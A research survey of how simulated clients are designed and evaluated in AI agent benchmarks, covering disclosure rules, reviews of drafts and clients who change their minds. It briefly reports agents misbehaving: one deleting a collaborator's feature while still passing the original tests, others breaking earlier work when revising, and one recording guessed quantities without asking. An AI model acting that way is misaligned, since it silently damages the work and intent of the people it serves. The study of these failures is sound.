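The rules are part of a longer prompt, and most of its other parts also affect what the client reveals. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, includes the full prompt for its simulated customer. *MultiVerse*, the benchmark of delegated errands, also includes its prompt.

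Both prompts start by giving the model a role. In τ²-bench, the model plays a customer contacting a service representative and is told to write one message at a time and paraphrase its instructions instead of reciting them. In the errand benchmark, it plays a passive, lazy user and is told not to act like the assistant, for example by opening a reply with "Sure, happy to help". This warning is probably necessary because most language models have been trained to be assistants.

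The next factor is the client sheet, which Barres and colleagues divide into the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what she doesn't know, and instructions for the conversation. In one airline task, Sophia Silva wants to book the same flight she has for May 10, and the sheet lists its flight number among the things she doesn't know. Without that entry, a model might invent a number when the agent asked for one. She also wants to bring a second passenger, but her instructions are to drop him if the price is above $500.

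τ²-bench has a two-sentence general rule that the customer should disclose information progressively and wait for the agent to ask for something specific. *MultiVerse* has a much longer set of rules with worked examples. If the agent asks who should receive an email, the user gives a name but not the address. A yes-or-no question gets only a yes or a no, and "can you tell me more" gets no information. Individual sheets can add their own rules, which override the general ones.

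The prompt also has to cover questions that the sheet doesn't answer. In τ²-bench, the customer treats anything missing from the sheet as unknown. The user in the errand benchmark can reply that he doesn't know, doesn't care or doesn't want to say. In professional work, an agent told "I don't know" has to look elsewhere, while one told "I don't care" can choose for itself. If the simulated audit manager says he doesn't care how the workings are laid out, the rubric can't fairly penalize the layout.

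Refusing to answer also stops the agent from getting facts from the client that it should look up itself. In one *MultiVerse* task, the user asks the agent to record a customer's extra order of bread rolls and croissants, to arrive at the same time as her existing order. The delivery time is in the order records, and the user's sheet has only the two quantities. The simulator sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls or the contents of the connected services, so it can't reveal the delivery time. The same arrangement would suit a professional task with reference files, where the client should know what he wants but shouldn't supply data the agent can find in the files.

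Limiting the length of replies also helps, since a longer reply has more room for facts nobody asked for. Finally, the prompt has to specify when the client may end the conversation. In τ²-bench, the customer sends one signal when her goal is met, another when the agent transfers her to somebody else, and a third when the sheet doesn't contain enough information for her to continue. The errand benchmark's user leaves when the agent clearly reports that everything is done or sends an empty message, and may leave if the agent gives up.

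### Vague questions, near misses and exact ones

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, set out an especially strict set of rules. They took real queries to a commercial AI assistant and removed information from them. In their example, somebody wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business meal, at about $120 per person and ideally with a private room, but tells the assistant only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The simulated user's prompt lists each hidden item with some trigger words and a ready-made reply. It then follows five rules:

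- If a question matches a hidden item in meaning, the user reveals that item briefly. "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" would match the budget.
- If a question matches nothing, the user gives a random noncommittal reply from a fixed pool, with no hints.
- The user never volunteers an item.
- The user releases each item once. If the agent asks for it again, the user repeats it or says "I mentioned that earlier", and the agent gets no further credit.
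- If one question matches several items, the user reveals all of them together.

Suppose the audit manager followed these rules and the agent began by asking whether he had any requirements for the testing. This is too vague to match either hidden number, so he might reply that he has no preference. The agent then asks how many rows he wants tested. This is a near miss, because the sample size depends on both hidden numbers but isn't on the sheet, and he might answer "you decide for me". Finally, the agent asks what confidence level and tolerable error to use. He gives both numbers in one reply, and the agent can work out that it needs 65 rows. Zhang and colleagues measure efficiency as the number of hidden items recovered per turn spent asking. Here the agent recovered two items in three turns, for an efficiency of about 0.67.

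The manager's first two replies are misleading, however, because he claimed to have no particular preference when he had two. An agent that believed him, chose 95% and 5%, and sampled 307 rows would lose marks. Both replies come from the published pool. They do no harm when the sheet has nothing relevant on it, but a vague question often touches on several hidden items at once. The manager could answer a vague question with "What do you mean?", which would reveal just as little without misleading the agent. For the near miss, he could truthfully say that he hasn't worked out the sample size.

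It is also hard to say what counts as a match. In one of the paper's illustrations, the agent asks the restaurant customer about "any requirements for your meal", and the customer reveals only the occasion. The budget and the private room are surely requirements too, so another model could reasonably have released all three items or none. The simulator, GLM-5.1, decides on the match and writes the reply in one step. Zhang and colleagues set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0.1. That should make its decisions more consistent, but not necessarily correct. Their human study checked the queries, the lists of items and the extraction of facts from replies, but not whether the simulated user should have released an item.

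There is still a good reason for a simulated client to refuse vague questions. If it revealed everything on its sheet when asked "anything else?", agents could learn to ask only that.

The disclosure rules rarely mattered in the study because most agents seldom asked questions. The seven models tested asked one on fewer than 11% of the vague queries, even though two human annotators who saw the missing details thought that at least 96% called for one. Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with 27 billion parameters to ask more. They generated candidate questions and the simulated user's replies in advance, and rewarded each question partly for the hidden items it recovered and partly for how complete the eventual answer was likely to be. The trained model asked a question on 88% to 91% of vague queries and only 5% of complete ones. Strict disclosure rules suit this kind of training because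 they make it possible to trace each recovered item to the question that drew it out.

### A client who can correct the agent

In *MultiVerse*, the simulated user can also reveal hidden information by correcting a wrong assumption the agent states. He may do this if he hasn't already given the information, the agent has named a specific value that conflicts with his goal, and the agent hasn't yet completed the action. He corrects only one value per turn and doesn't explain why.

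If the agent told an audit manager with these rules that it would use 95% confidence and a 5% tolerable error, he could reply "Actually, make it 90%". If the agent changed only that number and went ahead, it would test 230 rows, which is still far too many. If it restated the 5% first, he could correct that too. But if it said only that it would now calculate the sample, he would have no figure to correct.

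This arrangement rewards agents for the good professional habit of stating their assumptions before they act. Some of the other rules are less realistic. If the manager had already told the agent to use 90% and it then announced 95%, he would say nothing, because the prompt describes him as too lazy to repeat himself. Few audit managers would let that pass, but the silence serves a purpose in a benchmark, since an agent that ignores what its client said should bear the consequences.

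The rules make corrections optional, and the prompt tells the model to prefer silence or a short acknowledgement when in doubt. The model could therefore correct a mistaken assumption in one run and reply "okay" to the same assumption in the next. To make runs comparable, a task author could require a correction whenever all four conditions hold.

Human reviewers checked 100 conversations between this simulator and ten agent models, and found no breach of its guidelines in 97 of them (95% interval: 91.5% to 99.0%). In the other three, the user corrected a message that the agent had already sent, left out a requirement about how the agent should communicate, or approved a second message when his goal required only one. These are good results, but the simulator's job was fairly easy because the tasks have a median of one hidden item. The second reviewer of each conversation also saw the first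 reviewer's assessment, which may have made disagreement less likely.

A disclosure rule can only help an agent that writes to its client. In the setting that tests whether agents ask without extra behavioural instructions, the agent never consulted the user in 29.5% of attempts. In the bakery task, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for the quantities when it ran in one harness and recorded six bread rolls and 24 croissants, but in another harness it recorded one of each without asking.

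### Classifying the question before answering it

The simulators described so far decide whether to reveal something while they write the reply, with the whole sheet in view. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the decision from the writing. Its agents write SQL database queries for a user whose request is ambiguous, such as one about "elderly people" that gives no age. The task's author has linked each planned ambiguity to the part of the correct query that resolves it.

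When the agent asks a question, a language model first sorts it into one of three categories:

- AMB: the question is about one of the planned ambiguities.
- LOC: the question is reasonable but the author didn't plan for it. The program searches the structure of the correct query for the part that answers it.
- UNA: the user shouldn't answer, for example because the agent is trying to get the finished query.

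The simulator then writes a reply that fits the category. This makes errors easier to trace, because a researcher can see whether the simulator misclassified the question or classified it correctly but replied badly. The LOC category also covers unforeseen questions, which are a problem for handwritten client sheets, because the correct SQL query contains an answer to almost any reasonable question about itself. A consulting report has no equivalent source of answers, so a simulated client would need a fuller sheet or would have to say he had no view.

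Huo and colleagues tested both designs on 2,100 questions that experts had labelled with the right category. On questions the user shouldn't answer, ordinary one-step simulators failed up to 67.4% of the time, and two-step simulators failed as little as 2.7% of the time. These figures are the worst one-step result and the best two-step result, so the improvement for any particular model may be smaller. Another language model judged the replies.

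The two-step design may also give results closer to those with real users. Human experts played the user on 100 tasks with seven agent models, and the researchers compared each model's success rate with its rate with a simulated user. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the correlation was 0.84 for the two-step design and 0.61 for the one-step version. Seven models are too few to establish the difference, since the 95% interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.24 to 0.98. However, the gap was similar with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the simulator, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.54.

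For professional tasks, the same idea could separate questions about the client's preferences from questions the agent should answer from the files or its own expertise, such as what date the tax exclusion expires for the condo seller in DAYJOB.

### Do simulators follow their instructions?

Barres and colleagues had two annotators read each of 200 customer-service conversations and mark every turn in which the simulated customer broke its instructions, misused a tool or replied unnaturally. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. An error counted as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task.

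| Domain | Conversations | Errors | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Of the 67 errors in the airline and retail conversations, 30 were violations of the turn-taking rules, most of them harmless. In another 17, the customer invented or misstated a detail. In 15, the customer failed to mention something the instructions required, and these omissions caused most of the critical errors in the airline conversations. One airline customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if his outbound flight was unavailable. When the agent said it was unavailable and offered to search for another, he instead agreed and ended the conversation.

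That omission shows a weakness in conditional instructions. A client who only answers questions can wait to be asked, but this customer had to notice that a condition had been met and raise the matter himself. Many professional requirements are conditional in this way. For example, a client might accept a longer report if it includes a one-page summary, or want to hear about any supplier whose prices have risen by more than 10%.

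Telecom customers did better, which Barres and colleagues attribute to the environment. The customer has a simulated phone with 30 functions for reading and changing its settings. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer model checks the phone and reports the answer, so there is little need to invent one. In all eight telecom errors, the customer signalled a transfer to a human before the agent had made it. The annotators recorded no invented facts or missing requirements.

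The phone probably accounts for some of the drop in errors, but the tasks also differ in other ways. A program generated the telecom tasks from standard components, and the published example sheets contain fewer conditional wishes than the airline and retail ones, so the customer has less to forget. The drop in critical errors, from six in 50 retail conversations to three in 50 telecom ones, could also be chance. The drop in all errors, from 20 to eight, is more convincing. A simulated client in professional work could likewise consult a calendar or an old invoice instead of a written summary of it. Preferences are harder to handle this way because no device displays them.

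The problem persists in newer models. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted these customer-service tasks for Japan and compared three models in the customer's role. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the conversations. Each cell below gives the share of conversations with any customer error, then the share with a critical error, meaning one that affected the result.

| Model playing the customer | Agent: GLM-5.2 | Agent: Qwen3.5-397B | Agent: Qwen3.5-9B |
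|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% / 23.9% | 62.0% / 22.1% | 53.7% / 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.6% / 50.0% | 77.0% / 45.6% | 65.6% / 34.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.3% / 49.3% | 83.6% / 52.3% | 70.3% / 41.7% |

These rates aren't comparable with those in the 2025 audit, which used human annotators and English conversations. The Japanese study also counted unnatural Japanese as an error. But comparing the rows shows that changing the customer model roughly halved the critical errors with every agent. Qwen3-235B, which did badly here, is the simulated customer behind some existing leaderboards. As the customer, GLM-5.2 made no fewer errors when it was also the agent, so it doesn't seem to work better with a copy of itself.

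Yano and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge what had caused each failed run. With GLM-5.2 as both customer and agent, 63 of 342 retail runs failed. The judge attributed 36 of these failures to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and four to the benchmark. As agents improve, simulator errors will probably account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

When the researchers gave the customer model its general guidelines in English while still having it speak Japanese, the failures blamed on the customer fell from 36 to 12, and the agent's successes rose from 279 to 305. The other four agents tested also failed far fewer tasks because of customer errors. Most of these errors were customers ending the conversation too early, and only the guidelines covered when to end it. Some of the retail customers in τ²-bench made the same mistake by confirming an order change and leaving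 in the same message, before the agent could act. Letting the agent finish its work after the client has left would prevent some of these failures. It would also suit professional tasks, where clients don't usually stay in the conversation while someone writes a report.

The two analyses in *J-tau* don't fully agree. With GLM-5.2 in both roles, about 24% of conversations had a critical customer error, but the failure analysis attributed failure to the customer in only 43 of 834 runs, or about 5%. The two analyses may not cover the same conversations. Some critical errors may also have helped the agent, for instance when the customer revealed something too early. An analysis of failed runs can't detect those errors, which matter most when testing whether agents ask for information, because they let agents get credit without asking.

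### Strict rules or natural conversation?

Real clients volunteer information, answer half a question, change the subject and forget things, rather than following disclosure rules. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user leaves out most of this behavior, and they suggest that their results are an upper bound on what agents could achieve with cooperative people.

Under strict rules, the simulated client always answers an exact question fully and correctly, which makes it more cooperative than a real client in that respect. But it is also less forthcoming, because real people mention many things without being asked. An agent that explains its plan and leaves room for comment might learn a lot from a real audit manager and nothing from a simulated one. Tests with strict rules could therefore underrate agents that are good at conversation and overrate those that work through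 a checklist of precise questions.

A client's personality also affects how well agents do. Barres and colleagues gave some simulated telecom customers the persona of a 64-year-old retired librarian who panics about technology and shares information only when asked, and others the persona of a patient 41-year-old office administrator. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. They did about as badly with customers who had no persona as with the librarian, or worse, so leaving out the personality did not make the client easy or neutral.

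The argument for strict rules is that they make a score interpretable. If the client reveals the confidence level only when the agent asks about it, an agent that used 90% either asked or guessed. If the client sometimes volunteers it, the task is easier for some agents than for others. If the client forgets it, as SWE-Interact's simulated developer sometimes did with its requirements, the task can become impossible.

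Some natural client behaviour can be written into the rules, as Huo and colleagues do with patience. In the conversational version of their benchmark, the agent may ask as many questions as the task has planned ambiguities, plus a fixed allowance that is normally three. With four ambiguities, it gets seven questions and is told how many remain. This makes the simulated user equally patient with every agent, and a wasted question leaves the agent with fewer to ask, as it would with a busy client.

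Volunteering and forgetting could work the same way. The audit manager's sheet could have him mention in his second message, whatever the agent has written, that this is a low-risk area. It could also have him give only one number when the agent first asks for both, and supply the other if the agent asks again. Different items would probably need different rules, and AgentHabit already sorts a user's information into five classes. The author would set these rules before any agent started, so they would be the same for every agent, and a grader could tell from the transcript when each item became available. However, the simulator would have more instructions to follow, and the τ²-bench audit suggests that it would sometimes miss one.

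## How does a simulated client react to a draft or change its mind?

The golf-club manager realized he wanted pictures only when he saw a draft without them. If an agent had asked him beforehand what the document should contain, he would have answered honestly and not mentioned pictures. No disclosure rule can bring out a need like this, because the client has nothing to disclose yet. A simulated client with such needs has to look at a draft and react to it.

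*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 64 software and research tasks built around users of this kind. In its running example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most timed-out payments did go through and only the reply was lost, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so the agent can't learn it by asking.

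Each task has five requirements, fixed before the agent starts, and the opening instruction covers at most two of them. For every way of failing a requirement, the benchmark stores a consequence that the user would notice, such as an order charged twice. When the agent submits its work, a program privately checks it and selects the most important failure. The simulated user then receives the matching consequence and writes the next instruction. The simulated user never sees the requirements or the score, so it can't reveal them to the agent. The success rates of eight frontier models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they started from the partial instruction instead of the full specification, and feedback over four submissions didn't close the gap.

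The same researchers analysed 100 real conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself, just as it could have found the double charges in the logs. The rest presumably had to come from the user, so they are a stronger reason to simulate a client who reviews drafts.

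### A client who reads the draft

The simulated user in *AgentHabit* does this for everyday tasks, such as splitting an advertising budget or turning a staff survey into a one-slide recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol plays the user, with one prompt for answering the agent's questions and another for reviewing the agent's work. Both prompts include a sheet that sorts the user's information into five classes. The examples below are invented for the golf-club manager.

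| Class | What the simulated user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | Mentions it freely | The procedure covers stays by incoming members |
| On request | Gives it when a question touches the topic | New staff will use the document |
| Guarded | Gives it only when a question names the topic and any condition on the sheet is met | Two buttons in the booking software have the same label |
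| Withheld | Never says it, but lets it affect what he resists | He has never used the software himself |
| Delegated | Has no opinion and leaves the choice to the agent | The typeface |

A general question such as "anything else I should know?" gets a reply like "not really" and doesn't release a guarded fact.

For a review, the model receives the sheet, the conversation so far, the new draft, the previous draft and the number of changes the user is still willing to request. The prompt poses a single question: "could you actually take this and do the thing you need it for?" The model has to judge the draft against the reasons for the user's needs instead of ticking the needs off one by one. It then gives one of three verdicts:

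- **OK:** The user could use the draft, even if it is imperfect.
- **MORE:** The user can't use it yet, and complains about one thing. This is the unmet need highest on the sheet, which may be one the user has never mentioned.
- **GIVEUP:** The new version is no better than the last, or the user no longer believes that asking again will help.

The sheet can also list requests that the user might think of only at this point. The user may make one of these requests even while accepting the work, or may not mention it.

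The simulated client still withholds guarded facts when it reviews a draft. The manager could complain that new staff will get stuck at step four, but he couldn't explain that two buttons have the same label unless the agent asked. The prompt also forbids the client from inviting the agent to ask about something, and from complaining about a need as if the client had already stated it. Both rules probably exist because a language model playing a client easily starts coaching the agent.

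*AgentHabit* lets the simulated user request at most two revisions, to keep the conversations short enough for a language model to label the agents' behaviour, which is the benchmark's purpose. The cap would matter more in a graded professional task, because an agent whose first draft missed five needs would normally hear about only two of them and would have to discover the others through questions or from the files. With every complaint, the model playing the user also records which needs on the sheet the complaint refers to, in a field that the agent never sees. A grader could use this record to check whether the next draft fixed the problem.

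### Does a plausible complaint mean a correct verdict?

*AgentHabit* bases its simulated users' manner on WildChat-1M, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers took the messages people wrote after a substantial answer from the assistant and measured their grammatical fluency, politeness and variety of vocabulary. They also sorted the feedback into requests for clarification, rephrased requests, and objections with or without an explanation of what was wrong. They then sampled each simulated user's style and feedback habit in proportion to how often these appeared in the data. However, they assigned expertise and tolerance for imperfect work directly, so tolerance, the trait that most affects whether a user accepts a draft, doesn't come from the data.

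Three people who were not authors rated 74 of the simulated user's messages on a five-point scale. The messages averaged 4.55 for naturalness, 4.68 for fit with the context and 4.57 for consistency with the user's role. The raters saw the conversation up to each message but not the hidden description of the user, so they could judge whether "this is way too long" sounded like something a person would write, but not whether this particular person should have accepted the draft. The ratings are good evidence that the messages are plausible, but they don't measure agreement with real clients' verdicts, because no real people with the same needs reviewed the same drafts.

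In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users to test whether existing methods of evaluating simulators would detect them. One fault was an instruction to approve work despite errors or missing requirements. None of the four sets of measures they tested detected more than six of the ten faults, and some combined scores were higher for the users who approved flawed work.

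Some simulated users had the opposite fault and kept criticising work that met the requirements. This can happen when a researcher builds a user's profile from a real session that went badly, because the profile can turn the person's annoyance with one agent into a permanent trait. Anyone who writes client sheets from old comments on drafts could make the same mistake.

The unspoiled version of the simulator receives the contents of the agent's text files and summaries of tool errors, and is instructed to accept work only when this evidence supports the agent's claims. Simulated clients in professional tasks need similar evidence, because a client model that can't open the spreadsheet or see the slides can only review the agent's description of them.

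Real clients apply different standards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who supervised an agent had subjective views of what was good enough. Two audit managers could reasonably disagree about the same workpaper, and the tolerance on a client sheet determines which standard the simulated client applies.

### Comparing the draft with a hidden reference

A simulated client that has the finished product can judge a draft by comparing the two, without a standard of its own. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in ColBench, a benchmark of programming and web design. In the web-design tasks, the agent starts with a general description of a page and writes about 100 lines of HTML, the code that specifies a web page. A browser renders the code. The simulated collaborator, a model that can read images, compares the result with a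 reference page hidden from the agent, then describes the differences. The agent then tries again, for up to ten rounds. The score is the final page's similarity to the reference, measured with CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers.

In the programming tasks, the collaborator has a reference function and uses it to answer the agent's questions in words. Ten hidden tests check the agent's final function. These tasks therefore test the agent's questions, and only the web-design tasks involve reactions to a draft.

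Conversation helped with both producing pages and programming. GPT-4o's average similarity score was 68.6 when it had to produce the page in one attempt and 78.1 when it could show drafts. In programming, it passed all ten tests on 16.2% of tasks without a conversation and 40.4% with one.

The hidden reference makes the feedback consistent, but it also gives the simulated collaborator unusually precise wishes. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the product, but argue that the gain in reliability justifies the assumption. The scoring also penalizes an equally good page with a different layout. The method would suit jobs in which the client has something specific to match, such as a house style or last year's report.

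SWEET-RL, the training method that accompanies ColBench, also uses the hidden reference. A conversation gets a score only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which of the agent's messages helped. SWEET-RL therefore trains a second model, called a critic, to score each message using the reference, which the agent doesn't have access to.

1. The researchers take pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one with a better final result than the other.
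2. They train the critic so that its message scores add up to more for the better conversation.
3. At each turn, they sample 16 possible messages from the agent, and the critic ranks them.
4. They train the agent to prefer a message from the top half of the ranking to one from the bottom half.

In the second step, the critic learns by minimising

−log σ(β Σₜ A(oₜ⁺, aₜ⁺, c) − β Σₜ A(oₜ⁻, aₜ⁻, c)).

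Here A is the critic's score for a message, o is the conversation so far, a is the agent's message and c is the hidden reference. The plus and minus signs mark the better and worse conversations, β is a constant, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The last column shows how often its page was closer to the reference than GPT-4o's.

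| Training | Programming: passed all tests | Web design: closer than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| Preferring whole conversations that went better | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |

With SWEET-RL, the small model matched GPT-4o in programming. When the critic had no access to the reference, the success rate was only 31.2%, so most of the gain depended on the hidden information. A client sheet could presumably serve the same purpose in a professional task, because a critic with access to it could identify which questions were worth asking.

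### What else does a revision change?

A client who comments on one part of a report usually expects the rest to stay the same. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, meet this expectation. Five agents were given 266 research questions. Each question came with an expert rubric.

In one condition, the feedback came from that rubric. A judge model scored each criterion as absent, partly covered or fully covered, and explained each score. The researchers picked an unmet criterion at random, and GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the judge's explanation as a reader's comment. In a second condition, the comment concerned only the format, for example asking for bullet points or a short summary. In a third, the comment was always "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

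The agents nearly always acted on a comment about content, and fully met the chosen criterion 90% to 94% of the time. But they also damaged other parts of the report. Of the criteria that the previous draft had at least partly covered, an average of 31% scored lower after comments on content, and 21% after comments on format. Averaged over all three kinds of feedback, this share, called the break rate, ranged from 16% to 28% across agents.

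If a report covers 12 of 20 equally important criteria, a revision that fixes one more but damages 31% of the 12 makes three or four worse. Four of the five agents covered less of the rubric after a comment on content, by up to 11.5 points. Perplexity's agent also returned a report with no citations 68% of the time after the request to reflect.

By the fourth draft, the agents were still breaking about 20% to 30% of what they had covered, including some of their own earlier fixes. Reports from Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of all past comments after the first revision, but only 66% after the third. Comments that raised several problems at once led to better coverage and less damage. *AgentHabit*'s rule of one complaint at a time may be realistic, but it also gives an agent more chances to break finished work.

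Handing the revision to a separate model with a search tool helped. For OpenAI's agent, the break rate after comments on content fell from 29.6% to 10.7%, and coverage rose by 5.1 points instead of falling by 3.7. However, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell even further than it had without the separate model.

The agents in this study ran on old models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, so current ones may revise more carefully. However, o3, a stronger model, still had a break rate of 19.1% after comments on content when tested on ten questions. The measurements seem sound, since two authors checked 30 criteria that the judge had marked as broken and agreed with at least 95% of its scores.

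The simulated reader is easier to work with than a real client because its comments are clear and consistent with each other, while the researchers note that real clients' comments can be ambiguous or contradictory. Its comments also reveal part of the rubric. If a training task worked this way, an agent could submit a thin draft and wait to be told what was missing, so the client's comments should be based on the client sheet instead of the rubric.

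### Clients who change their minds

So far, the client's awareness of its needs has changed but the needs themselves have not. People also change what they want. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes such users in 341 tasks where an agent must specify a whole game, small app or website. The agent starts with a request of about 13 tokens, may ask questions for up to 20 rounds, and then writes a requirements document. The simulated user has a complete document with an average of 193 requirements.

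GPT-5.6 Sol plays three types of user taken from SWE-chat, where they account for about 80% of users. The expert nitpicker gives precise answers and keeps the same goals, the vague requester answers in broad terms, and the mind changer revises requirements during the conversation. Two annotators who didn't know which type they were reading identified it correctly in 95.8% of judgements on 180 conversations.

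A judge model compares the agent's document with the complete one. Each requirement scores 1 if the agent's document covers it, 0 if the document omits it and −1 if the document contradicts it. Alignment is the average of these scores. A question counts as useful if it clarifies at least one requirement. The first two columns of figures below are averages over six models.

| Simulated user | Useful questions | Alignment | Alignment, GPT-5.6 Sol | Typical rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol |
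|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert nitpicker | 44.8% | 0.609 | 0.842 | 2–3 |
| Vague requester | 17.7% | 0.433 | 0.681 | 14–15 |
| Mind changer | 20.8% | 0.439 | 0.659 | About 6 |

All six models did best with the nitpicker. With the vague requester, each question yielded little information, and most models continued asking questions for longer. With the mind changer, useful information often came only after several rounds, so an agent that stopped early would miss it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds with every type of user.

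The six models still did better when they asked questions. Their average alignment was 0.494 over all three types of user, compared with 0.212 without any questions. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol write the software, using the coding program Codex. On the website tasks, it scored 0.271 when working from the short request, 0.384 from a requirements document it had written without asking anything, and 0.659 from one it had written after a conversation. The scores for games and apps rose in the same order. These scores are averages over the three types of user, so they don't show how much worse the software was when the user kept changing requirements.

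The result for the mind changer is harder to interpret than the results for the other two users, because Chen, Zhong and colleagues score all three users' conversations against the same fixed document. The score is fair if the mind changer first asks for something else and then settles on what the document specifies, but if it ends up wanting something different, an agent loses marks for following the latest instruction. The changes also happen while the agent is asking questions, before any software exists. When a client changes its mind after seeing a draft, the agent must also decide how much of the finished work to keep.

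### Grading when the target moves

The simplest way to keep a task gradable when the client changes its mind is to plan the change in advance. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), a test of voice agents, has simulated users who withdraw a request, add one or change their priorities while the agent is working. Each change comes with a description of the correct response, such as leaving out a withdrawn task and reporting the remaining results. The benchmark also checks that the simulator made the right change at the right time. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) similarly attaches a planned sequence of goals to each of its 315 customer-service tasks, and measures both the agent's success and its recovery after a goal shift.

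An agent that fails after a planned change might have failed the original task as well. To test for this, *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves a coding agent's work partway through and continues from two identical copies, introducing a planned change in only one. Each change has to be relevant, meaning that ignoring it can ruin the result, and recoverable, meaning that the agent can still succeed. The checks for the changed copy cover the requirements that now apply and any earlier work that is still valid.

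The best of the 17 systems, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged copies and 24.79% of the changed ones. Only three of the 12 kinds of change concern what somebody wants, and the others affect things like code, tools and outdated evidence. But newly revealed constraints, the kind most like a client's late disclosure, were among the hardest. Thirteen systems never succeeded in both copies of those scenarios, and the best did so 16.2% of the time. Some of the overall drop probably reflects the additional checks. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a feature that a collaborator had just added and still passed all 39 original tests. Only the check on preserved work detected the deletion.

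The simulator can also make a task impossible by changing something it shouldn't. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, searched automatically for personalities that make agents fail. They excluded conversations in which the simulated user had changed the goal or the facts of the task. In ColBench's programming tasks, GPT-5.4 passed an average of 44.6% of the tests with the usual collaborator and 27.2% with the most difficult one they found. A check like this has to allow for any planned change of mind, or it will reject conversations that the task's author wanted.

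The audit task could include a planned change. The manager still wants 90% confidence and a 10% tolerable error, and the agent submits a list of 65 rows. After staff test the rows, the manager says that the area is riskier than he thought and that the tolerable error is now 5%. The sheet ties this message to the first submission, so every agent that submits a list receives it. The rubric for the first list does not change.

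The formula now gives 230 rows. A second rubric should check that the sample has 230 rows and still includes the original 65. An agent that keeps them needs to draw only 165 more at random from the remaining rows. If it instead redraws all 230 from the whole population, only about ten of the tested rows are likely to reappear, and the staff will have wasted roughly nine hours on the other 55.

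## How are simulators built for software, law, medicine and counselling?

The golf-club manager left out the screenshots because he hadn't thought of them. A man who wants his money back from a property company might not mention a receipt that weakens his case. A patient might forget an old operation, and someone in counselling might avoid talking about her father because it upsets her. Seeing a draft is enough to remind the manager of the screenshots, but the man probably has to trust his lawyer before he mentions the receipt.

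General personality traits, like those of the panicky retired librarian in τ²-bench, don't capture these differences well. They change how a client talks, but do little to determine which facts are missing or what would lead the client to reveal them. Researchers have therefore built simulators around the reasons clients in a particular field hold things back. The examples below come from website projects, Chinese civil litigation, general practice, hospital diagnosis and psychological counselling.

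### Software: details nobody has thought about

*REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who want a website. Its 101 projects open with requests that average about 22 words. The agent interviews the simulated client and can ask one question per turn for up to 20 turns, but it doesn't build anything.

Three doctoral students with experience of web projects wrote the hidden requirements. They took complete instructions from an existing web-development benchmark and rewrote them as lists of requirements. They then wrote short requests that kept the main functions but dropped details an interviewer would normally have to ask about. For example, a request might mention a search function but not the search criteria. Anything missing or vague in the short request became a hidden requirement. There were 632 in total, about six per site.

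A judge model first checks whether the agent's question concerns a requirement that is still hidden. If it does, the model playing the client receives only that requirement and answers in one to three sentences. If it doesn't, the client says politely that it doesn't care. The client model can't reveal other requirements because they aren't in its prompt. This design resembles the two-step simulator in BIRD-Interact.

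The weakness is that every mistake by the judge becomes a false statement by the client. If the judge fails to match a question about page layout to a hidden layout requirement, the client says it has no preference, and a sensible agent stops asking about layout.

Jin and colleagues checked the simulator against 33 recorded interviews about software for a hair and nail salon and for a chain of ski resorts, with 555 interviewer turns in total. They replayed each interviewer's words, had the simulated client answer, and compared whether it and the original interviewee revealed a requirement at each turn. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73. The simulator revealed something the interviewee had not in 8% of the relevant cases, and failed to reveal something the interviewee had in 13%.

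This evidence is weaker than it appears. In the replay, the researchers told the simulator whether each question was relevant, which is the hardest part of the decision. When they tested the judge separately on the same interviews, it never marked an irrelevant question as relevant, but it missed 9% of the relevant ones. The replay leaves out those mistakes. It also used the conversation history from the original interview, so a bad answer at one turn couldn't affect the next.

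The "real users" may not have been real clients either, because Jin and colleagues list the study that produced the interviews among those that relied on role-played stakeholders or students. A student who plays a salon owner without owning a salon may reveal the contents of a role description much as a language model does.

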